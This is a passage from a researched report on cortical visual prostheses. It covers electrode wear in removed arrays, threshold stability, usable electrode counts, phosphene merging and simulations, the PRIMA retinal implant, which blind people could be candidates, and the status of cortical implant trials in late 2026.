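| Electrodes covered in tissue | 50% | 72% |

The longer implantation left more damage of every kind, but there was only one person at each duration, so differences between the people may explain some of this. Also, some of the tissue on one array was brain membrane that came out with it, not scar tissue.

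The two remaining arrays had iridium oxide tips and had delivered current in seven sessions during the first month or so. On one array, 21 of the 28 stimulated tips that the team could grade had visible damage, compared with two of 28 on the other. The damage on the worse array followed the checkerboard layout of its wired electrodes, and the unwired ones between them were largely undamaged, so stimulation almost certainly caused the damage.

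Very little stimulation was enough, as no electrode had passed more than 160 µC of charge in total. At the study's highest setting, 100 µA with a first phase of 200 µs, that is 8,000 pulses, or less than half a minute of stimulation at 300 pulses per second.

Voltage explains better than total charge why only one array was damaged. The three electrodes that had passed the most charge were on the undamaged array, but the lowest voltage reached between the two phases of a pulse averaged −1.7 volts on the damaged array and −1.1 volts on the other. Within the damaged array, tips that had passed more charge at voltages below −0.6 volts, the lower edge of the water window, were more likely to be in poor condition. The same relationship did not appear on the undamaged array, and *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* cautions that voltages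 measured in a person are not directly comparable with those from a bench test.

A larger study found much less harm from stimulation. *Quantifying physical degradation alongside recording and stimulation performance of 980 intracortical microelectrodes* (Bjånes, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) examined ten arrays that had been implanted in three people with paralysis for 956 to 2,130 days, and one that had never been implanted. Six experts graded every electrode under an electron microscope for metal loss, damaged insulation and three other kinds of wear.

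Three of the arrays, all from one participant, had iridium oxide tips and had delivered current to produce sensations of touch. Each had 32 wired and 28 unwired electrodes in a checkerboard, which again allowed a comparison between neighbours. The stimulated tips had not lost significantly more metal than the unwired ones. Damage also did not increase with the charge delivered, although some electrodes had passed up to 8 millicoulombs, 50 times the maximum in the Pittsburgh study.

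Stimulation may still have affected the electrodes. The stimulated ones had slightly more insulation damage and more tissue stuck to them. Their metal was more often pockmarked, as if it had melted and gathered into beads, while the usual damage was cracking and flaking. But pockmarks appeared on a few platinum tips that had never delivered current, so stimulation cannot be their only cause. The lack of any electrical connection in the unwired electrodes may also explain some of what the experts saw.

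Bjånes and colleagues suggest that timing could explain the disagreement with the Pittsburgh study. All the Pittsburgh stimulation happened soon after surgery, before the boundary between electrode and tissue had stabilized. Impedance rose during the first 20 days and began to fall only after about a month. When impedance is high, the same current can push an electrode to a more extreme voltage.

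If that is the explanation, a smaller current would protect the coating most in the first weeks, but that is when a deep-learning model has the least data from its user and can reduce the current least. A cautious team might limit the current in the patterns it uses to collect data then, and leave the strongest patterns for later.

An array can look worse under a microscope than it performs. On the platinum arrays that had been in place for 956 days, 94 electrodes had some form of severe damage, yet 53 of these had still picked up clear signals from neurons shortly before removal. Of 72 electrodes used for touch, 61 could still produce a sensation at the end. In the Pittsburgh study, the stimulated electrodes with damaged tips had also recorded as well as the intact ones. The team suspects that stimulation had loosened the iridium oxide, and that the oxide fell off only when the surgeons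 removed the array or later.

Neither study delivered as much stimulation as vision would need. Even 8 millicoulombs is less than 1/700 of the 6.2 coulombs that Frederick and colleagues estimated for each electrode over five years in the Chicago trial. The removed arrays are good evidence about sudden damage from extreme voltages and about wear with little or no current, but they don't rule out slow wear from years of daily use.

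### How long implants for vision have lasted

The Chicago trial has the longest series of threshold measurements from electrodes inside the human visual cortex. The team measured some of the first man's thresholds up to 55 times over up to 1,022 days. Stephan and colleagues report only a few increases, all modest, and conclude that damage to the electrodes, scarring and changes in the neurons have not seriously reduced the implant's prospects. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* also describes stable electrodes at nine months.

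This result is far better than the one Chen and colleagues saw in their monkeys, though they note that the lifetime of Utah arrays varies greatly between animals. The Chicago stimulators are wireless, so they have no cable to tear and no connector through the skin. In BrainGate, whose arrays do have such connectors, skin irritation and similar changes at the site made up 35 of the 68 device-related adverse events that Xing and colleagues list.

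The Chicago results don't show that stimulation caused the small rises in threshold. Researchers may not be able to check this directly for a long time, because the trial's surgeons prefer to leave the stimulators in place permanently unless a participant asks to have them removed. Without removed electrodes to examine, researchers will have to judge wear from thresholds and electrical measurements.

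Surface electrodes have also lasted well. *Phosphene perceptions and safety of chronic visual cortex stimulation* (Niketeghad, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2020) describes one blind person who received eight surface contacts connected to an existing commercial neurostimulator. All eight produced phosphenes, and over 19 months the thresholds fell by an average of 5 to 12%. Damage to the cortex or the contacts from stimulation would more likely have raised them. The person had mild headaches and dizziness on three occasions, which passed within hours.

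That study prepared the way for Orion, the 60-electrode surface implant. Six people received it in 2018 and 2019. After a year, Healio (2019) reported five minor adverse events and one serious one, a seizure. *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* (Koff, 2026) summarises a conference talk on the six-year results, which include no further serious events. The team had changed the stimulation settings after the seizure, and none of the six had another. The change may have helped, but the seizure might not have recurred anyway, and Koff does not say whether the new settings used less current.

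Fewer than 4% of Orion's electrodes stopped working, or at most 14 of the 360. This figure comes from Vivani Medical (2026), the parent company of Cortigent, which now owns Orion. Only three people contributed to the second half of the six-year record because surgeons removed three of the devices after three years, according to Koff. They removed a fourth when the study ended.

The results do not separate the effects of stimulation from those of time, but few electrodes were lost. Orion's surface electrodes need far more current than electrodes inside the cortex, yet Orion lost a much smaller share of its electrodes than the touch implants did. The two studies may define a working electrode differently, and Orion's contacts are large and do not pierce the brain. Still, current strength is a poor guide to how long electrodes will last across different devices.

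## How many electrodes can be used: perception studies and simulations

To be usable, an electrode must have a threshold within the safety limit, keep working, and be able to run together with others. A lower current helps with these three conditions to very different degrees. Even an electrode that meets all three may not add a separate phosphene, and more phosphenes may not improve sight.

### Thresholds within the safety limit

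The 88 electrodes that gave the Spanish woman phosphenes had an average threshold of 66.8 µA, and Fernández and colleagues report a standard deviation of 36.5 µA. If the thresholds were spread evenly between the lowest (7 µA) and the highest (128 µA), the average would be 67.5 µA and the standard deviation 34.9 µA. These values are close enough to the actual ones that an even spread can be used to estimate how many of the 88 electrodes have thresholds below a given current limit.

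The estimates below are for the strict tissue limit of 4 nC per phase, the Chicago stimulator's maximum of 80 µA, and the 20 nC limit from touch research. With the Spanish team's 170 µs phases, 4 nC corresponds to about 24 µA and 20 nC to about 118 µA.

| Ceiling | Electrodes below it | Electrodes below it if every threshold fell by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 µA (4 nC) | about 12 | about 19 |
| 80 µA | about 53 | about 78 |
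| 118 µA (20 nC) | about 80 | 88 |

A 30% reduction in stimulation current makes about 25 more electrodes usable when the ceiling is 80 µA, because many thresholds lie just above that ceiling. It adds only about eight under the 20 nC limit, which most electrodes already meet. Under the 4 nC limit, most of the array remains unusable with or without the reduction.

The real numbers would be lower because a prosthesis stimulates above threshold. At 1.8 times threshold, an 80 µA limit would allow about 27 electrodes, or 41 after the reduction. These estimates also assume that choosing a better pattern lowers the threshold for seeing, which the 2026 study did not show.

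### Electrodes that keep working

Over the last four months of the Spanish trial, the average threshold of single electrodes rose 24%, from 64.8 to 80.4 µA. Fernández and colleagues give the increase as 19.4%, which is the rise as a share of the final value instead of the starting value.

The rise was 3.9 µA a month, compared with 3.5 µA a year in the people with touch implants. If it continued at that pace, a 30% reduction in current would delay the average electrode's return to 80.4 µA by about nine months. Four months is too short to tell whether the rise would have continued, and thresholds for groups of four electrodes stayed very stable.

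Lowering the current cannot help an electrode that has stopped producing phosphenes at any permitted current. This eventually happened to most of the tested electrodes in the monkeys with 1,024 electrodes.

### Driving many electrodes at once

An electrode can need less current when its neighbours are also active. Fernández and colleagues tested groups of 2, 4, 9 and 16 neighbouring electrodes. Pairs had almost the same thresholds as single electrodes, but the larger groups had significantly lower ones. In groups of four, the threshold fell by 28%, to 48.0 µA per electrode, although the total current rose.

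An invented ceiling shows how current and electrode count are related. Suppose the currents through all active electrodes may add up to no more than 1,000 µA. Then:

number of electrodes = 1,000 µA ÷ current per electrode

At 67 µA, 14 electrodes fit under the ceiling. At a hypothetical 47 µA, 30% less, 21 fit.

No study has established a limit of 1,000 µA, and a single limit may not apply to the whole visual cortex. The first Chicago recipient had a seizure at a lower total current than he tolerated in another session, in which the current was spread over many arrays.

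Stimulating electrodes in groups of four would allow 20 electrodes within the same limit, because each needs only 48 µA. But if the person sees each group as one larger spot, the device produces five phosphenes instead of 14.

A device can also stagger its pulses so that the electrodes don't all fire at once. In the Spanish trial, a complete pulse took 400 µs and each electrode had to deliver one every 3,333 µs, which leaves time for eight groups of electrodes to pulse one after another.

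How much this helps depends on whether the danger comes from the current at one instant or from everything the cortex receives during the cycle:

| Current per electrode | All electrodes at once | Eight turns, ceiling applies to each instant | Eight turns, ceiling applies to the whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 µA | 14 | 112 | 14 |
| 47 µA | 21 | 168 | 21 |

If only the current at each instant matters, staggering the pulses makes a far larger difference than lowering the current. With staggering, all 96 electrodes of the Spanish array could run at 67 µA, so a lower current would not add any. If the cortex instead adds up the pulses over the cycle, lowering the current helps and staggering does not.

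The evidence suggests that the effects of staggered pulses add up, at least in part. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, cite earlier research on retinal implants in which neurons combined pulses over 3 to 9 milliseconds. The Spanish cycle lasts 3.3 milliseconds, near the short end of that range. The Chicago team had also staggered its electrodes in the session that ended in the first man's seizure.

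A lower pulse rate would leave more time between turns. Fine and Boynton's model predicts little benefit from more than 64 pulses per second. At that rate a cycle lasts 15.6 milliseconds, which is enough for five groups if they must be 3 milliseconds apart, but only one if they must be 9 milliseconds apart. But the Spanish team found that 300 pulses per second needed relatively little charge per phase, so lower rates might require stronger pulses.

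The electronics also limit how many electrodes can be used at once. The Spanish stimulator could drive 16, so lowering the current from 67 to 47 µA would raise the number only from 14 to 16, even though the hypothetical ceiling would allow 21.

### Two electrodes, one phosphene

Electrodes that a device can safely drive together don't necessarily produce separate phosphenes. Fernández and colleagues stimulated 50 pairs of electrodes ten times each. In 76.4% of these trials the woman saw a single phosphene, about twice as large as one from either electrode alone. She saw two in the rest, mostly when the electrodes were far apart.

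A delay of a fraction of a millisecond between electrodes is far too short to prevent this merging. When the team stimulated neighbouring electrodes one after the other, the woman saw two distinct phosphenes 90% of the time only if the stimulation trains were more than 250 milliseconds apart. At that delay, she could always distinguish the phosphenes if the electrodes were at least 0.565 mm apart. A device that waited a quarter of a second for each phosphene could show only four per second.

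With up to 16 electrodes active at once, the woman recognised some letters, including i, L, C, V and O. When she had to choose between two letters, she was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other patterns produced nothing like the intended shape. In one case, stimulating a cluster of four electrodes and a separate cluster of three unexpectedly looked like an L to the participant. The team tried many patterns that she did not recognise as letters and concentrated on the ones that worked, so the scores come from a favourable selection of patterns.

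Sixteen electrodes were also enough for a simple task with a camera. The woman had to point to a white square that appeared in one of four places on a screen, and she was right in all 150 trials. After two days of training, her average time fell from 8.6 to 5.4 seconds. She scanned the screen by moving her head, which let a few electrodes sample many parts of the scene in turn.

### Where the figure of 625 electrodes comes from

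Experiments with sighted people in the early 1990s led to a widely used estimate that 625 electrodes in the visual cortex could be enough for slow reading and for navigating complex surroundings. The Elche group repeats this estimate in its review *Toward Long-Term Communication With the Brain in the Blind by Intracortical Stimulation* (Fernández, Alfaro and González-López, 2020).

In *Mobility Performance with a Pixelized Vision System* (Cha, Horch and Normann, 1992), seven students walked through a maze of cloth screens and hanging paper columns. They wore goggles with a small camera and a monitor, and a perforated mask over the monitor reduced the picture to a grid of dots. With 625 dots (25 by 25) and a 30-degree field of view, they walked almost as fast as the 0.83 metres per second they reached without the goggles, and adding more dots made little difference.

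The students needed about 40 practice trials to reach steady performance. Outdoors, students who knew the route walked it at normal speed, but those unfamiliar with it often had trouble finding their way. The estimate therefore applies best to trained people in familiar places.

Cha and colleagues fitted an equation to the walking speeds:

speed = 0.166 × log₁₀(number of dots) + 0.345 × log₁₀(field of view) − 0.278

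Doubling the number of dots adds about 0.05 metres per second to the students' speed, while doubling the field of view adds about 0.10, up to a field of about 30 degrees. Beyond that, the students slowed down because objects became so small in the picture.

If total current were the only limit on the number of electrodes, using 30% less current for each electrode would allow 43% more electrodes, for example 625 instead of 437. The equation predicts that this increase would raise walking speed by 0.026 metres per second, well below the equation's standard error of 0.078.

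More phosphenes may matter more for reading. Vurro, Crowell and Pezaris (2014), in *Simulation of thalamic prosthetic vision*, tested 20 sighted people with a simulated implant in the thalamus, a relay station between the eyes and the cortex. Roughly doubling the number of phosphenes let people read letters about 37% smaller, an improvement of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale that eye doctors use for reading acuity. By the same relation, 43% more phosphenes would let people read letters about 21% smaller.

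These simulations depend on how the phosphenes look. In the maze experiment, 625 dots, each less than a thirtieth of a degree wide, sat about 0.07 degrees apart in a perfect square grid 1.7 degrees across. According to Fine and Boynton, recipients of the Chicago implant informally described irregular phosphenes about half a degree across with dark areas inside. Phosphenes that large would overlap many of their neighbours in the grid.

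*Simulation of a phosphene-based visual field* (Cha, Horch and Normann, 1992) predicted that 625 electrodes in one square centimetre of cortex would give an acuity of about 20/30, which means seeing at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 30. The prediction assumes that every electrode produces a separate phosphene, but the electrodes would be 0.4 mm apart, as in the Utah array where phosphenes from pairs of electrodes usually merged. It also applies only to a very narrow view. Showing a 30-degree field with the same dots, as in the maze, reduced the effective acuity to 20/600.

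The third Chicago recipient has 544 electrodes, close to the estimate of 625, yet users of that implant cannot read. This does not refute the estimate, which is for ideal phosphenes, because some of the users' electrodes produce no phosphene and the rest don't form a neat grid. It does show that the number of implanted electrodes is a poor measure of sight.

### Tracing a shape instead of showing it at once

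How a device activates its electrodes can matter more than how many it has. *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision* (Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of presenting letters through surface electrodes, in blind volunteers and in sighted people who had electrodes in place for epilepsy treatment.

When the team stimulated several electrodes at once, the phosphenes merged. In one sighted patient, five electrodes produced two large blobs instead of five spots. When the team stimulated them in sequence, along the path of a letter, the participants saw the letter. The paper compares this to feeling a letter traced on the palm, which is much easier to recognise than the same letter pressed into the skin all at once.

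One blind participant with six stimulated electrodes correctly named 37 of 40 letters from a set of four. Another, with five electrodes, identified 14 of 15 patterns from a set of five. Neither had trained on the shapes. The first participant also distinguished upward from downward lines in 26 of 30 trials at a rate of 86 lines a minute, and correctly identified 33 of 36 shapes from a set of three at 30 a minute.

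The team also produced phosphenes between electrodes by dividing the current between two neighbours, a technique called current steering. With two electrodes on the cortex, one blind participant saw phosphenes at five distinct positions along a line. This reduced the number of electrodes needed, but didn't reduce the current. At the middle position, each electrode carried 70% of its usual current, for a total of about 5.3 mA, compared with 3.6 or 4 mA when either was used alone.

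Without current steering, tracing mostly avoids the problem of summed current because only one electrode has to be active at a time. A device could trace a shape with 20 electrodes at about the same peak current as with five, so a lower current would not increase the number it could use. But tracing takes time, and Fernández and colleagues point out that it is hard to trace several objects at once, or objects that move or change shape.

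The experiments could not measure how much better tracing was, because simultaneous stimulation produced no recognisable shapes to compare. A later study, *Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex* (Bosking, Oswalt and colleagues, 2022), tested simultaneous stimulation with 313 groups of surface electrodes in 11 sighted epilepsy patients. Pairs more than 4 mm apart tended to produce two phosphenes, and closer pairs tended to produce one. Groups of three produced phosphenes in a consistent arrangement, though it shifted, rotated and changed size from trial to trial. The patients could tell simple patterns apart but did not see recognisable forms.

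The difficulty is partly due to spacing. With electrodes 4 mm apart, a square centimetre of cortex has room for only about six separate phosphenes. Penetrating electrodes can do better, as the Spanish woman's letters show, but her phosphenes often merged, which suggests that finer electrodes do not solve the problem completely.

### How the cortex limits a phosphene

Fine and Boynton built a computer model, which they call a virtual patient, to predict what a person with a cortical implant would see. The model is based on the receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which a neuron responds to light. Receptive fields are tiny near the centre of gaze and larger towards the edge. Many are elongated, and some parts respond to light while others respond to dark.

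The model first calculates how current spreads from the electrode and how strongly it excites the cortex at each point. It then adds up the receptive fields at those points, weighted by the strength of the response, to predict the phosphene. So even if a pulse excited only one neuron, the phosphene would be about as large as that neuron's receptive field.

Fine and Boynton took most of the model's numbers from studies of the visual cortex and adjusted only the sensitivity to current for each experiment. The predictions agreed well with phosphenes that patients had drawn, with a correlation of 0.83 for size (1 would be a perfect correlation).

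The model uses this rule for the spread of current:

current at distance *d* = current at the electrode ÷ (1 + K × *d*²)

K describes how quickly the current weakens with distance from the electrode's edge. If the current is well above what a neuron needs, the radius of excited tissue grows roughly with the square root of the current. A 30% reduction in current would then shrink the radius by about 16%.

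Electrode size has an appreciable effect on phosphene size only above a radius of about 1 mm. Reducing the radius of a large surface electrode can therefore shrink its phosphene and reduce overlap with neighbouring ones. For the small electrodes used inside the cortex, the model predicts almost no change, because receptive fields already set the phosphene's size.

The Spanish results fit this prediction. Fernández and colleagues reported that raising the current through one electrode made its phosphenes brighter, up to about 90 µA, but not significantly larger. Fine and Boynton cite the same trial as evidence that phosphenes grow with current, which does not match that report. A lower current in a penetrating electrode may therefore make a phosphene dimmer without making it sharper.

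Lower current could still reduce the number of neurons that two neighboring electrodes both excite. Electrodes 0.4 mm apart excite some of the same neurons if their currents spread far enough, and weaker currents spread less far. But even if the electrodes excite separate groups of neurons, those groups can have overlapping receptive fields, and changing the current will not separate the fields.

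Fine and Boynton's simulations also cast doubt on the value of adding more electrodes to the part of the cortex that represents the centre of gaze. Engineers have often expected this part to offer the finest detail because it is very large, but in the model, neighbouring electrodes there produce phosphenes in almost the same place. Of three simulated arrangements, the one with the fewest electrodes produced the clearest image. Its electrodes were spaced more widely in the central part than towards the edge.

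Even very many electrodes may not give sharp sight. *UW model shows cortical implants like Elon Musk's Blindsight unlikely to exceed normal human vision* (University of Washington, 2024) includes two images of a cat, one made with 45,000 pixels and the other with 45,000 simulated electrodes. The electrode image is much blurrier. Fine and Boynton conclude that the organisation of the cortex, rather than engineering, will probably limit the resolution of these implants for the foreseeable future.

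People with normal sight see details much finer than a single neuron's receptive field because the brain compares the responses of many neurons. A star in the night sky excites hundreds or thousands of neurons, each differently. An electrode excites the neurons around it without reproducing those differences, so the resulting image resembles an average of their receptive fields.

The model's limit therefore applies to stimulation that cannot select particular neurons. Fine and Boynton acknowledge that closer electrode spacing could improve resolution if a device could select neurons with very small receptive fields. Their model leaves out electrical and complex neural interactions between electrodes, fading during long stimulation, and every visual area beyond the primary visual cortex. The Spanish array lay near the border between the primary visual cortex and the next visual area, so the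 model may describe it less accurately.

The model leaves out interactions between electrodes, yet it still predicts that letters drawn with simultaneous stimulation will be hard to read. Fine and Boynton suggest that the brain fails to group the phosphenes into a shape. If they are right, stray current is not the main cause, and reducing the stimulation current would not make these letters readable. Weaker and better chosen currents could help, however, if interactions between electrodes contribute much of the confusion.

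### Better control or more electrodes

Fernández and colleagues warn in their 2020 review that adding electrodes may not improve sight by itself. Doubling the number of electrodes without better understanding their combined effects would produce more phosphenes, but also more unexpected results like the unintended L. Better control of the evoked response could make the existing electrodes more useful, and the 2026 study is an early attempt at such control.

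Calibration is one practical reason to expect a gain. Measuring thresholds for all 96 electrodes in the Spanish trial took 20 to 30 minutes. At the same pace, 625 electrodes would take about two to three hours, not counting tests of combinations. According to the review, the fitting methods used for retinal implants are unworkable at this scale. It suggests finding good settings by recording the brain's response or using machine learning, and the 2026 study did both.

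Controlling the stimulation can also directly reduce the number of electrodes needed. Current steering produced five positions with two electrodes, and tracing produced readable letters with five or six. Neither result required a lower threshold or a new implant. A model of how electrodes interact could reveal similar effects that engineers would not think to test, though the 2026 study's public accounts do not report any.

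Controlling the recorded activity does not yet reliably control what a person sees. In the Spanish study, the woman reported a phosphene in only 74.7% of the trials in which stimulation increased activity around the electrodes. A target more detailed than an increase in activity might predict her reports better.

Better control and more electrodes would also make each other more useful. With about 100 electrodes, better control can plausibly make phosphenes more predictable and more even in brightness, and perhaps keep some of them from merging. Reproducing the activity behind a sharp point of light would take far finer control. Fine and Boynton write in *Brain Implants Like Neuralink's Blindsight Help Restore Sight, But Face Pixel Problems*, an article for Discover Magazine, that it would require thousands of electrodes as well as the correct pattern of responses.

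Training may also improve what the user can recognize. Using the same electrodes throughout, the Spanish woman learned to tell a small o from a capital O with 90 to 95% accuracy after 70 trials, and reached 100% in the last sessions. A study comparing two stimulation methods would have to switch between them in random order, because otherwise this learning could look like an advantage of the method tested last.

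Researchers can first test some of these choices on simulated patients. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation for the differentiable optimization* presents a simulator for this purpose, which lets a program adjust the stimulation step by step to improve the simulated picture. Fine and Boynton similarly suggest using virtual patients to generate training data for deep-learning systems. But their present model leaves out how electrodes interact in the brain, so a program trained on it could not learn those interactions. The 2026 network had to learn them from the man's own cortex.

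## Blind people whom retinal implants cannot help

Because a cortical prosthesis requires brain surgery rather than eye surgery, it makes most sense for people whose blindness a retinal implant cannot treat. Whether a retinal implant can help depends on where the damage lies along the path from the eye to the brain.

### What a retinal implant needs

Photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells in the retina's outer layer, convert light into electrical signals. Bipolar cells pass these signals to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve and carry the signals towards the brain. A retinal implant replaces only the photoreceptors. It stimulates bipolar or ganglion cells in the inner retina, so that layer must have survived and the optic nerve must work.

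Shah, Pathuri and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*, explain that retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease, kills photoreceptors but spares much of the inner retina. Age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which destroys central vision in older people, can also leave enough of the inner retina for a retinal implant to stimulate.

Glaucoma damages a later stage of the visual pathway. Fluid drains poorly from the eye, the pressure inside rises, and ganglion cells die, according to Cavaleri, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Visual Neurorestoration*. An implant might still excite the bipolar cells, but in the worst cases too few ganglion cells would remain to pass the signal on.

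Disease or injury of the optic nerve breaks the connection between eye and brain, and ganglion cells tend to die once their fibres are damaged. The woman in the Spanish trial lost her sight through toxic damage to the optic nerve. Retinal implants also cannot help people who have lost their eyes. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* mentions one such person, who received a cortical implant in the same trial and could locate objects accurately with it. Severe injury or advanced disease can also destroy the inner retina along with the photoreceptors, which leaves a retinal implant nothing to stimulate.

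### Causes and numbers of blindness

About 43.3 million people were blind in 2020, and the number could reach 61 million by 2050, according to World Health Organization figures in the *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*. Cavaleri and colleagues give a lower total of 36 million and list these leading causes:

| Cause | Blind people worldwide | What could help |
|---|---|---|
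| Cataract | 15.2 million | Surgery to replace the lens |
| Glaucoma | 3.6 million | Not a retinal implant, if too few ganglion cells survive |
| Uncorrected refractive error | 2.3 million | Glasses |
| AMD | 1.8 million | A retinal implant, for some |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.81 million | Depends on how much of the inner retina survives |

Cataract and refractive error cause by far the most blindness, and neither calls for an implant. Glaucoma is the leading cause of blindness that doctors cannot reverse. It blinds twice as many people as AMD and accounts for 8 to 10% of all blindness, depending on which estimate of total blindness is right. In the United States, where about 1.08 million people are blind, glaucoma causes 26% of blindness among Black Americans and almost 29% among Hispanic Americans.

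The number of candidates for a cortical implant is probably far below 3.6 million. The World Health Organization's definition of blindness includes people who can still count fingers, and an implant would put that useful sight at risk. Cortical trials have recruited people who see nothing or can barely tell light from dark. But the table leaves out people with optic nerve injuries or lost eyes, who would add to the number of candidates.

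### What the PRIMA implant achieves

The most successful retinal device so far is PRIMA, a chip 2 mm square and 0.03 mm thick that surgeons slide under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector in the glasses sends it to the chip as near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns that light into electrical pulses, which stimulate the bipolar cells above it. The light also powers the chip, so it needs no wires.

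In *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025) tested the PRIMA system in 38 people, with an average age of 79, at 17 hospitals in five European countries. All had geographic atrophy and vision no better than 20/320 in the eye to be treated. Geographic atrophy is an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration (AMD) in which patches of photoreceptors die, and it affects about 5 million people worldwide.

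After a year, the researchers could test 32 of the 38 people. With the implant, 26 of them could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before surgery, and the average gain was about 25 letters. At home, 27 could read letters, numbers or words. The implant did not reduce the natural sight around the damaged patch, so people could use both kinds of vision together.

Much of the gain depended on magnification. Without zoom, the participants' average acuity through the implant was 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by the pixel size and about as sharp as their existing vision at the edge of the damaged area. The glasses can enlarge the picture up to 12 times, which let some participants read much smaller print. PRIMA's gain was roughly twice that of ordinary magnifiers and implanted telescopes, which typically add about 12 letters, but the trial had no control group using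 those aids.

The surgery caused 26 serious adverse events in 19 people. The most frequent was raised pressure in the eye, and four events were severe, including a retinal detachment. Most of the 26 events occurred within two months and cleared up within another two. A questionnaire on how vision affected daily life showed no change after a year. Holz and colleagues point out that the trial was too small for the questionnaire to detect a difference and that the questions may not suit people with such poor sight.

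In October 2026, the manufacturer reported that three years after surgery, 14 of the 18 people whose sight it could assess had gained at least 15 letters, and the average gain had risen to 29 letters (Science Corp., 2026). But the trial began with 38 people, and those who had benefited least may have been less likely to return for testing, which would raise the average. Even if all 20 missing participants had lost the benefit, the implant would have worked for 14 of 38 people, or 37%.

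Science Corp's PRIMA implant received the CE mark, which allows it to be sold in the European Union, in July 2026. The company can now sell it in 30 countries, according to *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The company planned a few dozen implantations in 2026 and about 200 in 2027. Each device may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet approved it by October, and in November the company raised $400 million to expand in Europe and prepare a US launch (Stan, 2026, *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*).

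PRIMA may also help with other diseases that kill photoreceptors. A person with Stargardt disease, an inherited loss of central vision, received the chip in Sydney in May 2026. The patient saw single letters in the first training session and read words in the second, according to the company's account in IT之家's *Neuralink前总裁的视力芯片，让遗传性眼病患者重新读出了单词* (2026). The company's chief executive, Max Hodak, compares the view to looking through a straw, in black and white, but expects later chips to show a wider field. Shrinking the pixels from 100 µm to 22 µm could also improve acuity from 20/420 to 20/80.

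None of these improvements would help a person whose optic nerve no longer works, because even a better retinal chip needs that nerve to carry its signal to the brain.

### Who could use a cortical implant

A candidate needs a visual cortex that still responds to stimulation. Before implanting the Spanish trial's arrays, the Elche team can check this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which excites the cortex through the skull with a magnetic pulse. In one man, such pulses reliably produced phosphenes, and the team used their location to help choose where to place the array.

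A good candidate must also have been able to see earlier in life. The Chicago team seeks volunteers who lost their vision as adults and had normal or nearly normal vision for at least their first ten years (Modern Retina's *Intracortical visual prosthesis*, 2026). During childhood, signals from the eyes help shape the connections in the visual cortex. In people who are blind from birth, parts of this cortex serve other functions, such as processing touch when they read Braille. Stimulating these parts might produce no phosphene, or a sensation they have never learned to interpret as sight. It might also disturb abilities that now depend on that tissue.

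It is uncertain how serious this obstacle is, because a trial that excludes people blind from birth cannot measure it. A ten-year rule is a cautious cut-off rather than a known biological limit. Someone who lost their sight at eight may have a cortex better suited to an implant than someone who saw poorly until losing their sight at twelve.

Damage to the visual cortex is a more definite barrier. An electrode cannot excite neurons that have died, whatever current it delivers. For people who have had a stroke, the location of the damage therefore decides whether an implant is possible:

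- A stroke that destroys the visual cortex removes the tissue the implant needs. If it destroys the cortex on both sides of the brain, the person can be completely blind with healthy eyes, and a cortical prosthesis could not help.
- A stroke in the fibres leading to the visual cortex may leave the cortex itself alive. Stimulation could work in principle. But most such strokes affect one side of the brain, so the person loses half of the visual field and keeps the other half, and brain surgery would be hard to justify.
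- Loss of blood supply to the optic nerve, sometimes described as a stroke of the eye, leaves the cortex intact. One participant in the Spanish trial had lost his sight this way in both eyes.

Even a healthy visual cortex is difficult to reach. Most of the primary visual cortex lies inside a deep fold between the two halves of the brain, where short electrodes inserted from the surface cannot reach it. Two people with equally responsive cortex may therefore benefit differently from the same implant.

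### Where the cortical trials stand in late 2026

Cortical visual prostheses are available only through research. The trials are small, and participants join mainly to help researchers find out whether the devices are safe and useful.

The Chicago implant had three recipients by November 2026. Two announcements almost certainly refer to the third operation. Modern Retina reported it on May 21 from a press release by the Illinois Institute of Technology, which developed the device, and Rush University Medical Center, where the operation took place, announced it on October 29. Both accounts describe a third recipient with 34 stimulators and 544 electrodes, and Philip Troyk, who leads the project, still spoke of three implanted participants in Laws's November article.

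In the first two operations, in 2022 and 2024, the surgeons decided where to place the stimulators as they worked, but in the third they aimed for locations chosen in advance. Planning the locations could matter more than reducing the current, since some of the first man's arrays had never produced a phosphene in ordinary testing. According to Troyk, the participants went home the day after surgery and have no lasting medical side effects.

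The first recipient could barely perceive light before the operation. Nine months later, he could make out striped patterns with an acuity of about 20/4,000 or better. PRIMA's users reached about 20/417 without zoom, roughly ten times finer, although the tests were different. With an ordinary or heat-sensing camera, the Chicago device also provided cues about which way someone was walking and whether a chair was occupied. These were laboratory demonstrations, and the team next wants to learn what recipients can do with the implant in daily life.

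The Spanish trial had tested four people by early 2026, including the man in the 2026 study whose cortex responded to the deep-learning model's patterns. Surgeons remove each array after about six months, so neither he nor the other participants can keep using the device.

Cortigent plans a large trial of Orion, the surface implant whose six-year results included one seizure, to support an application for approval. In Australia, Monash University is preparing to test Gennaris, a system of up to 11 wireless tiles with 43 penetrating electrodes each, in people. In three sheep, researchers stimulated through seven tiles for a total of more than 2,700 hours without seeing harm to the animals' health. That is over four times the total stimulation time for all five people with touch implants, though it was spread over seven tiles.

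Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has attracted more attention than any of these groups but has published no result from a person with its visual implant, Blindsight. The FDA gave the device Breakthrough Device status in 2024, which speeds up development and review but does not mean that the device works. A Neuralink engineer said in a June 2025 presentation that stimulation made monkeys look towards the intended spot in more than two-thirds of trials.

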